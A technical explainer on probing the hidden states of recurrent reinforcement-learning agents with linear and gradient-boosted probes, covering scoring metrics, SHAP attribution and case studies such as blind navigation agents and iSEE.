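# Linear and gradient-boosted probes on recurrent hidden states: what probe accuracy shows about what an agent represents

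## What is a probe, and what does it read in a recurrent agent?

A probe is a small predictive model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network, to test whether the activations contain information about a concept. For example, if a probe can predict from the activations alone whether a target object is in view, the activations contain that information. Researchers began using probes on language and vision networks in the mid-2010s, and later on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward in a game or a simulated house.

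Many of these agents are recurrent, meaning that the network passes a vector of numbers from each time step to the next. This vector, called the hidden state, is the network's memory. Probing a recurrent agent means training a classifier on the hidden state. Probes often score well, but it is much less clear what a good score shows about the agent.

### Why an agent needs memory

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, used this example to explain why a game-playing network needs some record of earlier frames. They made the game harder by blanking each frame with probability one half. Their network received one frame per step and still played well, because its recurrent layer combined frames over time. Some units in that layer responded to events such as the ball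 bouncing off a paddle, which no single frame can show.

Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a true state $s_t$ at each step, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on it. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) point out in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a policy that uses only the current observation is suboptimal in general. The full history of observations and actions would be enough to act on, but it grows with every step, so the agent needs a summary. One summary that keeps everything the agent needs to act well is the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything observed so far. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives the usual view that recurrent networks learn to approximate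 such a summary.

Leeftink and colleagues think the hidden state needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. If they are right, a trained agent may well drop a fact that doesn't affect what it should do, even if a researcher is probing for that fact.

In a recurrent agent the summary is the hidden state $h_t$. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the update and the output as

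$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad y_t = R(h_t).$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step. Whatever the network retains from earlier steps has to come through $h_{t-1}$.

The two classic choices for $f$ are the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). A GRU first computes a candidate vector $\tilde h_t$ from the new observation and the old hidden state, with a "reset gate" that sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. It then mixes old and new, unit by unit:

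$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, and $z_t$ is the "update gate", a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. If a unit's value is 0.8 and its candidate value is −0.5, a gate of 0.1 moves it to 0.67, keeping most of the old value, while a gate of 0.9 moves it to −0.37, replacing most of it. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state that gates erase from and add to, and an output vector that passes a gated portion of the cell state to the rest of the network. Both count as hidden state for a probe, because the cell state can hold information even when the output gate is nearly shut. Newer agents often use state-space models or linear recurrent units, which update the memory by a simpler linear rule but are probed the same way.

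The function $R$ is the policy head, the part that turns memory into action. In the simplest agents it is one linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden units for each action, and a softmax then converts the sums into probabilities. Hausknecht and Stone's network also has a linear layer, but its outputs estimate the long-run reward from each action. Linear probes are appealing partly because they also take a weighted sum of the units, so they have the same kind of access to the memory as a linear policy head.

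### How a probing experiment runs

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that move through simulated rooms looking for a named object. A visual encoder processes the camera image, a GRU with 512 units provides memory, and a linear layer produces the action probabilities.

1. **Run the agent and record $h_t$ at every step.** Usually the agent steers. Dwivedi and colleagues instead fed their agents routes that people had steered, with deliberate collisions and detours, because a well-trained agent makes few mistakes and would have supplied few examples of them.
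2. **Label every step from the simulator.** The simulator holds the exact distance to the target, whether the target is visible, and which nearby spots the agent could reach. The agent never receives these labels.
3. **Freeze the agent.** Nothing the probe learns may flow back and alter the network.
4. **Train the probe** to predict the label from $h_t$. Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees; a linear probe is the more common choice.
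5. **Test the probe on unseen episodes.**

The last step is easy to get wrong because hidden states from neighbouring time steps are often nearly identical, so randomly splitting individual time steps puts near-copies of the training data in the test set. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, avoids this by splitting the data 70/30 by episode, so no episode appears in both sets. Allchin also points out that when the agent chooses the actions in step 1, a high probe score may mean that the memory tracks the state of the environment, or only that the agent keeps the environment in a few states that are easy to tell apart.

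### The linear probe

For a yes-or-no concept, the standard linear probe is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The probe learns one weight per hidden unit, collected in $w$, and one constant $b$. It multiplies each unit's value by its weight, adds the products and $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability. With more than two classes, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and uses softmax instead of $\sigma$.

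Suppose an agent has two hidden units, the concept is "the mug is visible", and training the probe has produced the weights $w = (2, -1)$ and the constant $b = -1$. The results for four test steps might be as follows.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Weighted sum plus constant | Probability of "visible" | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | visible |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | visible |
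| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.33 | not visible |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | not visible |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies all four steps correctly. No cut-off on either unit alone would do that. Unit 1 is higher on the third step than on the second, though the mug is visible on the second and not on the third, and unit 2 has the same problem with the first and fourth steps. Because the information is in the combination of units, researchers train a probe on the whole vector rather than look for a single "mug unit". A linear probe can only draw a straight boundary, here the line where twice unit 1 minus unit 2 equals 1, and classify everything on one side as "visible".

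### What the scores mean

Accuracy, the share of test steps the probe gets right, is the most common score and the easiest to misread. Suppose the mug is visible in 50 of 1,000 test steps. A "probe" that ignores the hidden state and always outputs "not visible" is right 95% of the time. A second probe that catches 40 of the 50 visible steps and raises 30 false alarms is right 96% of the time.

| Score | Always "not visible" | Second probe |
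|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 96% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 88% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Recovery | 0 | 0.20 |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. *F1* combines precision (the share of the probe's "visible" verdicts that are correct, here 40 of 70) and recall (the share of visible steps it catches, here 40 of 50) by taking their harmonic mean. *Recovery* is Allchin's measure of how far the probe gets from the majority-class score towards a perfect one:

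$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}.$$

The second probe scores well on balanced accuracy and poorly on recovery, and both figures are correct. Recovery measures the reduction in errors relative to the constant answer, which is one fifth here (40 errors instead of 50). Balanced accuracy weights one missed mug as heavily as 19 false alarms.

Two other scores are common. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" step a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" step. Guessing gives 0.5, and the score does not depend on the choice of cut-off. For quantities such as distance, the usual score is *R²*, which is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better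 than predicting the average, and it can be negative on test data. Some papers instead report the correlation between predicted and true values, which is less strict. A probe whose predicted distances were all twice the true values would have a perfect correlation but a bad R².

The majority class matters for recent results too. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes a linear classifier trained on the hidden state of a recurrent predictor, using 2,048 trajectories and an 80/20 split. The classifier predicts the state of an automaton, a small machine that tracks the agent's progress through its task. Accuracy was 99.6% in both tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, and 94.1% in a grid world, where it varied by about ten points either way. An accuracy of 99.6% would be a recovery of 0.995 if five automaton states were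 equally common, but only about 0.6 if the robot spent 99% of its time in one state.

### Where the method came from

Researchers were training classifiers on networks' internal vectors by 2015. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two groups that used them that year to test what word embeddings encode about grammar and meaning. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio chose linear classifiers partly because the training problem is convex. It has no inferior local solutions, so a low score is not the result of an unlucky training run.

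In ResNet-50, a deep image network, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes at naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The deeper layers had no new information about the picture, because each layer computes its output from the one before it and can only keep or lose information. Alain and Bengio's explanation is that depth changes the form of the information, and a linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum can pick up a concept in that form. They also found that layers with random weights can help. In a small digit-recognition network, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained.

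Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, applied the idea to recurrent memory. They studied a GRU with 15 units, not an agent, that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and had to output the answer. They wanted to know whether it worked out each bracket separately and stored the partial results (a recursive strategy) or kept one running total (a cumulative strategy). The two strategies require different values in memory. Just after the 3 in "(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))", for example, a network using the recursive strategy would hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, and one using the cumulative strategy would hold 6, the total so far.

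They trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each sequence of values from the hidden state. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. The classifiers also predicted whether the network was due to add or subtract next, with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine. Testing two hypotheses on the same hidden states is a better design than reporting one high score, because a hidden state that simply holds a lot of information would raise both scores. However, the cumulative probes did badly on expressions whose brackets pile up on the right, which a true running total should handle easily. The result is also a little less surprising than it looks, since the network was trained to make its final answer available to a linear output layer, and a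 running total is an early version of that answer.

### Decodable, used, represented

Hupkes and colleagues took high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the probed information. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used stronger language in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They said that their capture-the-flag agent had "knowledge" of a feature of the game if logistic regression on its internal state predicted the feature accurately. Statements like these combine three claims that need different evidence.

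The weakest claim is that the concept is *decodable*, meaning that a stated kind of probe predicts it from the hidden state on unseen episodes better than a stated baseline does. A probing experiment can establish this by itself, provided the baseline is fair and the probe has not memorised its labels. Researchers check for memorisation with control tasks that have random labels.

A stronger claim is that the agent *uses* the information. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that it cannot show this, because the experimenter trains the probe separately, without involving the network's own task. A hidden state may carry the wall colour of the first room for a whole episode even though no action depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, lists "the model uses this property" among the conclusions probing cannot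 support, and recommends probes as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. For an agent, the test is to change the information in the hidden state and see whether behaviour changes as expected if the agent uses it.

The strongest claim is that the agent *represents* the concept. Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, as Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, but philosophers use the word more strictly. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) describes a street map of Toronto that carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to find their way. Harding's criteria require that the information be present and used, and also that the representation can be wrong. If an agent represents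 the mug as visible, it should be possible for its hidden state to be in the "visible" condition while the mug is behind a door, and for the agent to head for the mug anyway.

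## What have linear probes found in the memories of trained agents?

Jaderberg and colleagues ascribed "knowledge" to an agent that plays Capture the Flag in a modified version of the first-person game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two move through a randomly generated map, and a team scores by carrying the other team's flag to its own base. Fifteen times a second, the agent gets an 84 × 84 colour image of what is in front of it. Its memory consists mainly of two LSTMs, one that updates at every step and one that updates once every 5 to 20 steps.

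### Two hundred questions about a game

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. For each feature they trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of both LSTMs, using 4.5 million game situations and balancing the classes so that a rare event counted as much as its absence. They cross-validated by episode, training on two thirds of the games and testing on the remaining third, until each third had been tested.

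Under their definition, an agent knows a feature if the regression "accurately models" it, so knowledge here means decodability. Their main example is "both flags are stray", meaning both flags are lying away from their bases. The probe for this feature reached an AUC of 91% on the trained agent and 70% on a baseline agent trained by playing against copies of itself.

So a weighted sum of the agent's hidden units carries a good deal of information about stray flags, even in games the probe wasn't trained on. This result is weaker than the claim that the agent knows when both flags are stray. Suppose both flags are stray 2% of the time, and the probe's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each class. A probe with an AUC of 91% could then detect 83% of the moments when both flags are stray, but it would also raise false alarms on 17% of the other moments, so about nine in ten of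 its alarms would be false.

The probe may also be picking up information that is in the current image and needs no memory, since players can see the status of the flags on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues looked at one hidden unit that tracks whether an opponent holds the flag, and in their example the unit became sensitive to the on-screen information just after the carrier lost the flag. The questions about the past do little to rule this out, because twenty frames is at most 1.3 seconds and a flag's status will often be the same as it was a second ago.

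The agent behind the 70% baseline also differed in other ways. It had a single LSTM, trained without a varied population of partners and opponents, and played much worse, and any of these could account for the 21 points. Comparing the agent with itself is more informative. Jaderberg and colleagues probed it before training and at several stages during it, and found that features of its own base became decodable first, then those of the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Features related to tagging opponents and the teammate's situation came later. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so training must have caused the change, though a better player also gets into different situations.

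They also looked for single units that could each predict a feature without a full probe. For each feature they picked the unit and cut-off that best separated yes from no, and called the unit selective if this rule was right on more than 97% of steps over 100 games. The trained agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two. One of the four was active only when the teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games that information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 it was in one. The 97% is plain accuracy, though, so the threshold is hard to meet only for situations that come up often.

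The simplest way to rule out the screen, or any other current input, as the source of a probe's accuracy is to hide the concept from the agent after the first step. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) does this with pairs of GRU agents. Each agent receives a private state, one of three values, at step 0 and never again. In all ten training runs, a linear probe on the hidden state recovered the agent's own value with an accuracy of 1.000 at all ten steps. For the other agent's value, the probe was at chance (0.334) at step 0 and reached 0.999 by step 2, after two rounds of messages. The first result has to come from memory, although an untrained GRU might also hold one of three values for ten steps. The second might not, because a message that arrives at step 2 could carry the answer by itself. The chance score at step 0 does show that the probe fails when the information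 isn't there.

### What a blind agent's memory holds about collisions

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied an agent with no camera and no sense of touch. The agent has to reach a given point in a digital copy of a real house it has never been in. It can go forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. At each step it receives the location of the goal, its own position and heading relative to the start, a signal for being close to the goal, and its previous action.

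The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%), but it took longer paths. The usual measure, SPL, is the shortest possible path length divided by the length of the path taken, averaged over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. The blind agent had an SPL of 62.9% and the sighted one 83.0%. Without memory, the blind agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about a thousand steps.

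The agent spends most of its time following walls. To study how it detects them, Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on all 3,072 numbers in its memory (three LSTM layers, each with 512 hidden and 512 cell values) to predict whether the last action had ended in a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time in buildings that were new to both agent and probe. They then retrained it with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and kept only the ten units with the largest weights, which still gave 96% accuracy. When plotted, the values of these units formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns.

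Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned a collision sensor. That may be right, but detecting a collision takes only the previous action and two successive positions, all of which are inputs. The simulator has no noise, so an unobstructed forward move always changes the agent's position by 25 cm. If the last action was "forward" and the agent went from (1.00, 2.00) to (1.25, 2.00), it moved freely. If it got only to (1.05, 2.00), it hit something. Three of the four clusters largely correspond to the previous action.

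The 98% therefore needs a comparison with the same probe trained on those inputs. A linear probe might do badly on them, because the distance between two points is not a weighted sum of their coordinates, so the comparison should also include a small nonlinear classifier. If the nonlinear classifier does well and the linear one doesn't, the LSTM has computed a collision signal from positions, but that computation needs only one step of history. Wijmans and colleagues also compare the 98% with random guessing (50%) rather than the majority-class score, which is probably higher.

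In navigation tasks, the agent's inputs often nearly contain the quantity being probed. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied an LSTM that steers a simulated drone through traffic. They found that information about the task became less decodable from its hidden state when another controller had temporarily taken over. The drone receives its distances to the edges of the airspace at every step, and its position follows from those by subtraction, so decoding the position would reveal little about memory. Decoding the positions of other aircraft would be a better test, because traffic reports arrive intermittently and sometimes drop out, so the agent has to rely more on memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that a linear probe can recover a foraging agent's position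 relative to its arena, but not its egocentric orientation.

### A map, or a record of the route?

The blind-agent study's evidence for the maps in its title comes from a nonlinear decoder. Wijmans and colleagues fed the agent's final memory into a network with two fully connected layers and a stack of convolutional layers, which produced a 96 × 96 floor plan marking each square as free or blocked. They scored the floor plan only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had been, on 5,000 episodes in new buildings. For a baseline, they moved an untrained copy of the agent along the same routes and trained the same kind of decoder on its memory.

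The score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of squares in both the true and the predicted region divided by the number in either. The trained memory scored 32.5% and the untrained one 12.5%. If the true and predicted regions each cover 100 squares, an IoU of 32.5% means they share about 49 squares, and 12.5% means they share about 22.

Because both networks followed the same routes, the difference must be due to training, but what training added is less clear. The agent receives its position at every step, so its memory might hold little more than the route. A decoder that had learned what houses look like could mark the route as free space and fill in plausible walls around it. The decoder did something like this when the agent had followed one wall, tending to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs such general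 knowledge of buildings. Training a third decoder on the list of positions instead of the memory would show how much of the 32.5% can be decoded from the route alone.

The researchers found that the agent's memory is an incomplete record of its route. Another nonlinear decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when they gave it a memory from a different episode. It did worse on excursions, the loops in which the agent wandered off and came back. They think the agent forgets detours that don't help it reach the goal.

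The map result did not carry over cleanly to an agent with a depth camera.

| Agent | Score | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | IoU | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted | IoU | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Sighted | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

For the sighted agent, probes on the untrained memory do better than probes on the trained memory on one score and worse on the other, and Wijmans and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They suspect that an agent that can see the walls has less reason to store them. This fits the view of Leeftink and colleagues that a hidden state needs to keep only what the best action depends on.

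### Moving a memory into another agent

Wijmans and colleagues' strongest experiment uses no labels. After the blind agent reached its target, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, put that agent at the original starting point, and gave it the same target. The second agent had the same architecture and inputs, but they trained its weights separately, rewarding it for navigating with memories copied in this way.

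With the inherited memory, the second agent had an SPL of 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first. Only part of that 22-point gap is due to the memory. The researchers left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. They also ran two controls, one with an empty memory and one with the memory of an untrained network led along the same route. The trained memory beat both by 13 points, so a second agent with no useful memory scores about 72%. The 13-point gain is still large, and the untrained control shows that it doesn't come from simply passing the route through an LSTM.

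Here the experimenter changes the contents of a memory and measures what an agent then does, whereas a probe's accuracy shows only that some function of the memory matches the experimenter's labels. The second agent is given no definition of a map, and the memory helps it only if it contains information that a navigating network can use.

But the second agent learned to read the memory, so it is a powerful decoder trained on reward instead of labels. Its success shows that the memory contains information useful for navigation, but not that the first agent used that information in the same way.

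The experiment also doesn't quite settle whether the memory holds a map. The second agent did equally well going from the target back to the start, so it was not just replaying a list of moves. It also left the first agent's path: in episodes where that path had been inefficient, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on it on the way to the target, and 0.55 metres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory includes guesses about free space that the first agent never visited. However, 0.32 metres is hardly more than one forward step, and a remembered route with the loops taken out and the corners cut would explain most of these results about as well as a map would.

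Conrad and colleagues designed a hidden-state transplant that doesn't need a specially trained reader, because the same policy produces the memory and reads it. They ran the same simulated flight twice, once normally and once with another controller taking over for 20 steps. In a third run, they replayed the normal flight and swapped in the hidden state from the interrupted flight at the step when the interrupted drone had regained control. The drone was then where it would normally have been, but with the memory of an interrupted flight, so any change in behaviour had to come from the memory. Their findings suggest that a disturbed memory prolongs the trouble after an override, because it changes the drone's actions, which change its path and then its later memories. This is evidence that the agent uses its memory, but swapping the whole hidden state can't show which variable in it matters.

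Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, tried to disturb an agent's memory more selectively. Their GRU agent solves 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around it. They turned each path into a small greyscale image and used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of hidden units and a weighted sum of pixels that rise and fall together, then looks for further such pairs. The first ten pairs each had a correlation above 0.8. When Jin and Jia disturbed the hidden state along those ten dimensions, the agent's paths became twice as long and its success rate halved. This links the decodable part of the memory to behaviour more closely than a probe can. However, they collected the hidden states from well-rehearsed loops, where memory and path are bound to change together. Almost any large disturbance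 to memory will also hurt navigation, so the damage is specific to these dimensions only if equally large disturbances along other dimensions do less harm.

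## How do gradient-boosted trees probe a recurrent layer?

A linear probe can miss a concept even when the hidden state contains everything needed to work it out. Suppose the target is visible exactly when two hidden units have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two units separates "visible" from "not visible", but gradient-boosted trees can find a pattern like this. Dwivedi and colleagues used them in their navigation study, which they call iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts). They also used the trees to rank the units of the agent's memory by importance, and this ranking is harder to interpret than the probes' accuracy.

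### Adding up small trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single units. The first test might be whether unit 1 is above zero, and the second, on both branches, whether unit 2 is above zero. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a number, which the tree predicts for every time step that reaches that leaf. Those two tests are enough to capture the same-sign concept. Because each test involves only one unit, a tree has to use a staircase to approximate the diagonal boundaries that a linear probe can draw.

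Single trees tend to be inaccurate. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, showed how to combine many of them by gradient boosting. The model starts as a constant $F_0$, the single number that gives the lowest loss on the training data. In round $m$, the procedure computes how the prediction for each time step $i$ should move to reduce the loss $L$:

$$r_i = -\left.\frac{\partial L(y_i, F)}{\partial F}\right|_{F = F_{m-1}(h_i)}.$$

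It then fits a small tree $T_m$ to these values and adds a fraction $\nu$ of it to the model:

$$F_m(h) = F_{m-1}(h) + \nu\, T_m(h).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at time step $i$ and $y_i$ is the label. If the loss is half the squared error, $r_i$ is the residual $y_i - F_{m-1}(h_i)$, so each tree learns to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no concept, the model predicts log-odds, and $r_i$ is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.

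Suppose a probe uses two hidden units to predict an agent's distance, in metres, from its starting point. To keep the arithmetic short, each unit is either low or high, each tree makes one split, and $\nu$ is 0.5.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | True distance | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| low | high | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| high | low | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
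| high | high | 10 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The starting constant is the average, 4 metres, so the residuals are −4, −2, 0 and 6. A split on unit 1 puts the first two time steps in one leaf, with an average residual of −3, and the last two in another, with an average of 3. A split on unit 2 gives leaves with averages of −2 and 2, which would remove less of the squared error, so the first tree uses unit 1. Adding half of the tree's output to the constant gives predictions of 2.5 metres for the first two time steps and 5.5 metres for the last two.

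The residuals are now −2.5, −0.5, −1.5 and 4.5. Splitting on unit 1 would give leaves of −1.5 and 1.5, and splitting on unit 2 gives −2 and 2, so the second tree uses unit 2. Over the two rounds, the total squared error falls from 56 to 29 and then to 17.

More rounds would help, but one-split trees can never fit these data exactly, because a sum of such trees gives unit 1 the same effect whatever the value of unit 2. In the data, switching unit 1 from low to high adds 4 metres when unit 2 is low and 8 metres when unit 2 is high. Fitting this difference requires a tree with two levels of splits. A tree of depth $d$ can combine up to $d$ units along one path. Dwivedi and colleagues used a depth of 10.

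Adding only a small fraction $\nu$ of each tree can lower the error substantially. In one of Friedman's simulations, adding each tree in full ($\nu = 1$) gave the lowest error after 15 trees, at 48% of the error of the best constant prediction. With $\nu = 0.125$, the lowest error was 32% of that baseline, reached after 146 trees. Friedman could not fully explain why small steps help so much.

Dwivedi and colleagues used a popular implementation described by Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*. It uses the second derivative of the loss as well as the first. If $g_i$ and $q_i$ are the first and second derivatives for time step $i$, the best value for a leaf is

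$$w = -\frac{\sum g_i}{\sum q_i + \lambda},$$

with the sums running over the time steps in that leaf. For half the squared error, every $q_i$ is 1, so the leaf value is the sum of the residuals divided by the number of time steps plus $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the "high" leaf in the first round above would have been 6/3 = 2 instead of 3. The penalty pulls small leaves strongly towards zero and barely affects large ones.

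To choose a split, XGBoost compares the two new leaves with the one they replace. Writing $G$ and $Q$ for the sums of $g_i$ and $q_i$, the gain from a split into left and right is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{G_L^2}{Q_L + \lambda} + \frac{G_R^2}{Q_R + \lambda} - \frac{(G_L + G_R)^2}{Q_L + Q_R + \lambda}\right] - \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each extra leaf. Applied to 512 hidden units, this amounts to a search over every unit and many cut-offs for each, repeated at every branch of every tree.

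### Dividing the credit among units

The trained probe may contain hundreds of trees. To find which units it relies on, one could count how often the trees split on each unit or add up the gains from those splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that both measures can be misleading. In their example, a tree predicts disease risk from fever and cough. When they changed the tree so that a cough added more to the risk, both measures gave cough less importance. The altered tree split on cough first, and splits near the root often have smaller gains than those below them.

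They recommend SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, had adapted from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. In a probe, the hidden units are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the units in the set $S$ are known. The credit for unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

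where $N$ is the set of all $M$ units. The bracket is the change in the prediction when unit $i$ becomes known. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is the average over every order in which the units could become known.

A two-level tree that reproduces the distances in the table exactly predicts 10 at the time step where both units are high. With neither unit known, the average prediction is 4. Knowing that unit 1 is high raises it to 7, and learning that unit 2 is also high raises it to 10, so each unit adds 3 in this order. In the other order, unit 2 raises the prediction from 4 to 6, and unit 1 raises it from 6 to 10. Averaging the two orders gives unit 1 a credit of 3.5 and unit 2 a credit of 2.5. The credits sum to 6, the difference between this prediction and the average.

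Researchers usually rank the units over a whole dataset by their average absolute credit. Over the four time steps, this average is 3.0 for unit 1 and 2.0 for unit 2.

With 512 units the formula involves $2^{512}$ sets, too many to enumerate. Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm, Tree SHAP, that computes exact SHAP values for trees in time that grows with the square of the depth instead of exponentially with the number of inputs. They could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. This is a good practical reason to probe with trees, since most other nonlinear models allow only approximate SHAP values.

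A ranking computed exactly may still not be the right one. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only way of dividing the credit that has certain desirable properties, but the proof takes $v$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of $v$ remains open and affects the result. "Only the units in $S$ are known" can mean averaging over the other units' values in similar cases, or replacing them with values drawn independently. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem with each. Independent replacement feeds the model combinations that never occur in the data, such as one unit high and another low when the two always move together. Averaging over similar cases gives credit to units the model doesn't use if they are correlated with units it does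 use.

Redundant units are a particular problem for a recurrent memory. Suppose the agent also has a unit 3 that is always equal to unit 1. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a duplicated input, units 1 and 3 would each get 1.67 at the time step above, and unit 2 would get 2.67. Unit 2 now ranks first, although the predictions haven't changed. Tree SHAP gives no credit to units that the trees never split on, so if training happened to use unit 1 and never unit 3, unit 1 would keep its 3.5 and unit 3 would get zero. Neither result helps much in finding where the agent keeps the information.

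*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which exact Shapley values give more credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction than to a relevant one. This doesn't show that such functions are common among trained probes, but it does mean that a unit's high Shapley rank needs to be checked with another method.

### What iSEE found in the navigation agents

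Dwivedi and colleagues studied agents that look for a named object and agents trained to reach a given location (point navigation). They used two visual encoders for each task, a ResNet and a simpler convolutional network.

People steered the routes for 59 training trajectories and 42 validation trajectories. These contained about 28,000 and 20,000 time steps respectively, or roughly 475 per trajectory. For each concept, the researchers trained XGBoost probes of depth 10 on the GRU's hidden state, and the same kind of probe on randomly initialised networks as a control.

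One group of concepts was reachability, meaning whether the agent could move to a particular nearby spot without hitting anything. The probe's predictions correlated with the true labels at 0.45, and its AUC was 0.75. This is well above chance, but the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the labels, so it is weak evidence that the agent accurately represents the obstacles around it.

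Reachability is also a weak test of memory, since the current camera image often shows whether the spot ahead is blocked. Training the same trees on the visual encoder's output would show how much the GRU adds. Target visibility, which the probes could also predict, is a weak test of memory for the same reason. An agent looking for a mug needs to recognise one in the image, so it would be surprising if the layer that feeds the policy lacked this information.

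Visit history, meaning whether the agent has already been at its current location, is more interesting because a single image usually can't show it. The probes had some success with this concept too, but a flexible probe might use indirect clues without any record of places visited. For example, an agent in an unfamiliar-looking corner late in a trajectory is more likely to be somewhere new than one that has just turned around. The trees failed on some of the other concepts.

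In the controls for the point-navigation agents, probes could also predict reachability from untrained networks. Random layers can preserve much of their input, so the information may pass from the image to the GRU without the agent having learned anything about obstacles. Dwivedi and colleagues list the encoding of reachable locations, which would help the agents avoid obstacles, among their main insights. To show that training produced this encoding, the probes would have to be clearly more accurate on trained networks than on untrained ones, so the control result weakens the evidence for point navigation.

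### Top-ranked units that hardly change

The researchers also used SHAP to find the units that contributed most to each probe's predictions. For the agent's distance from its starting point, the top-ranked units were nearly constant over time.

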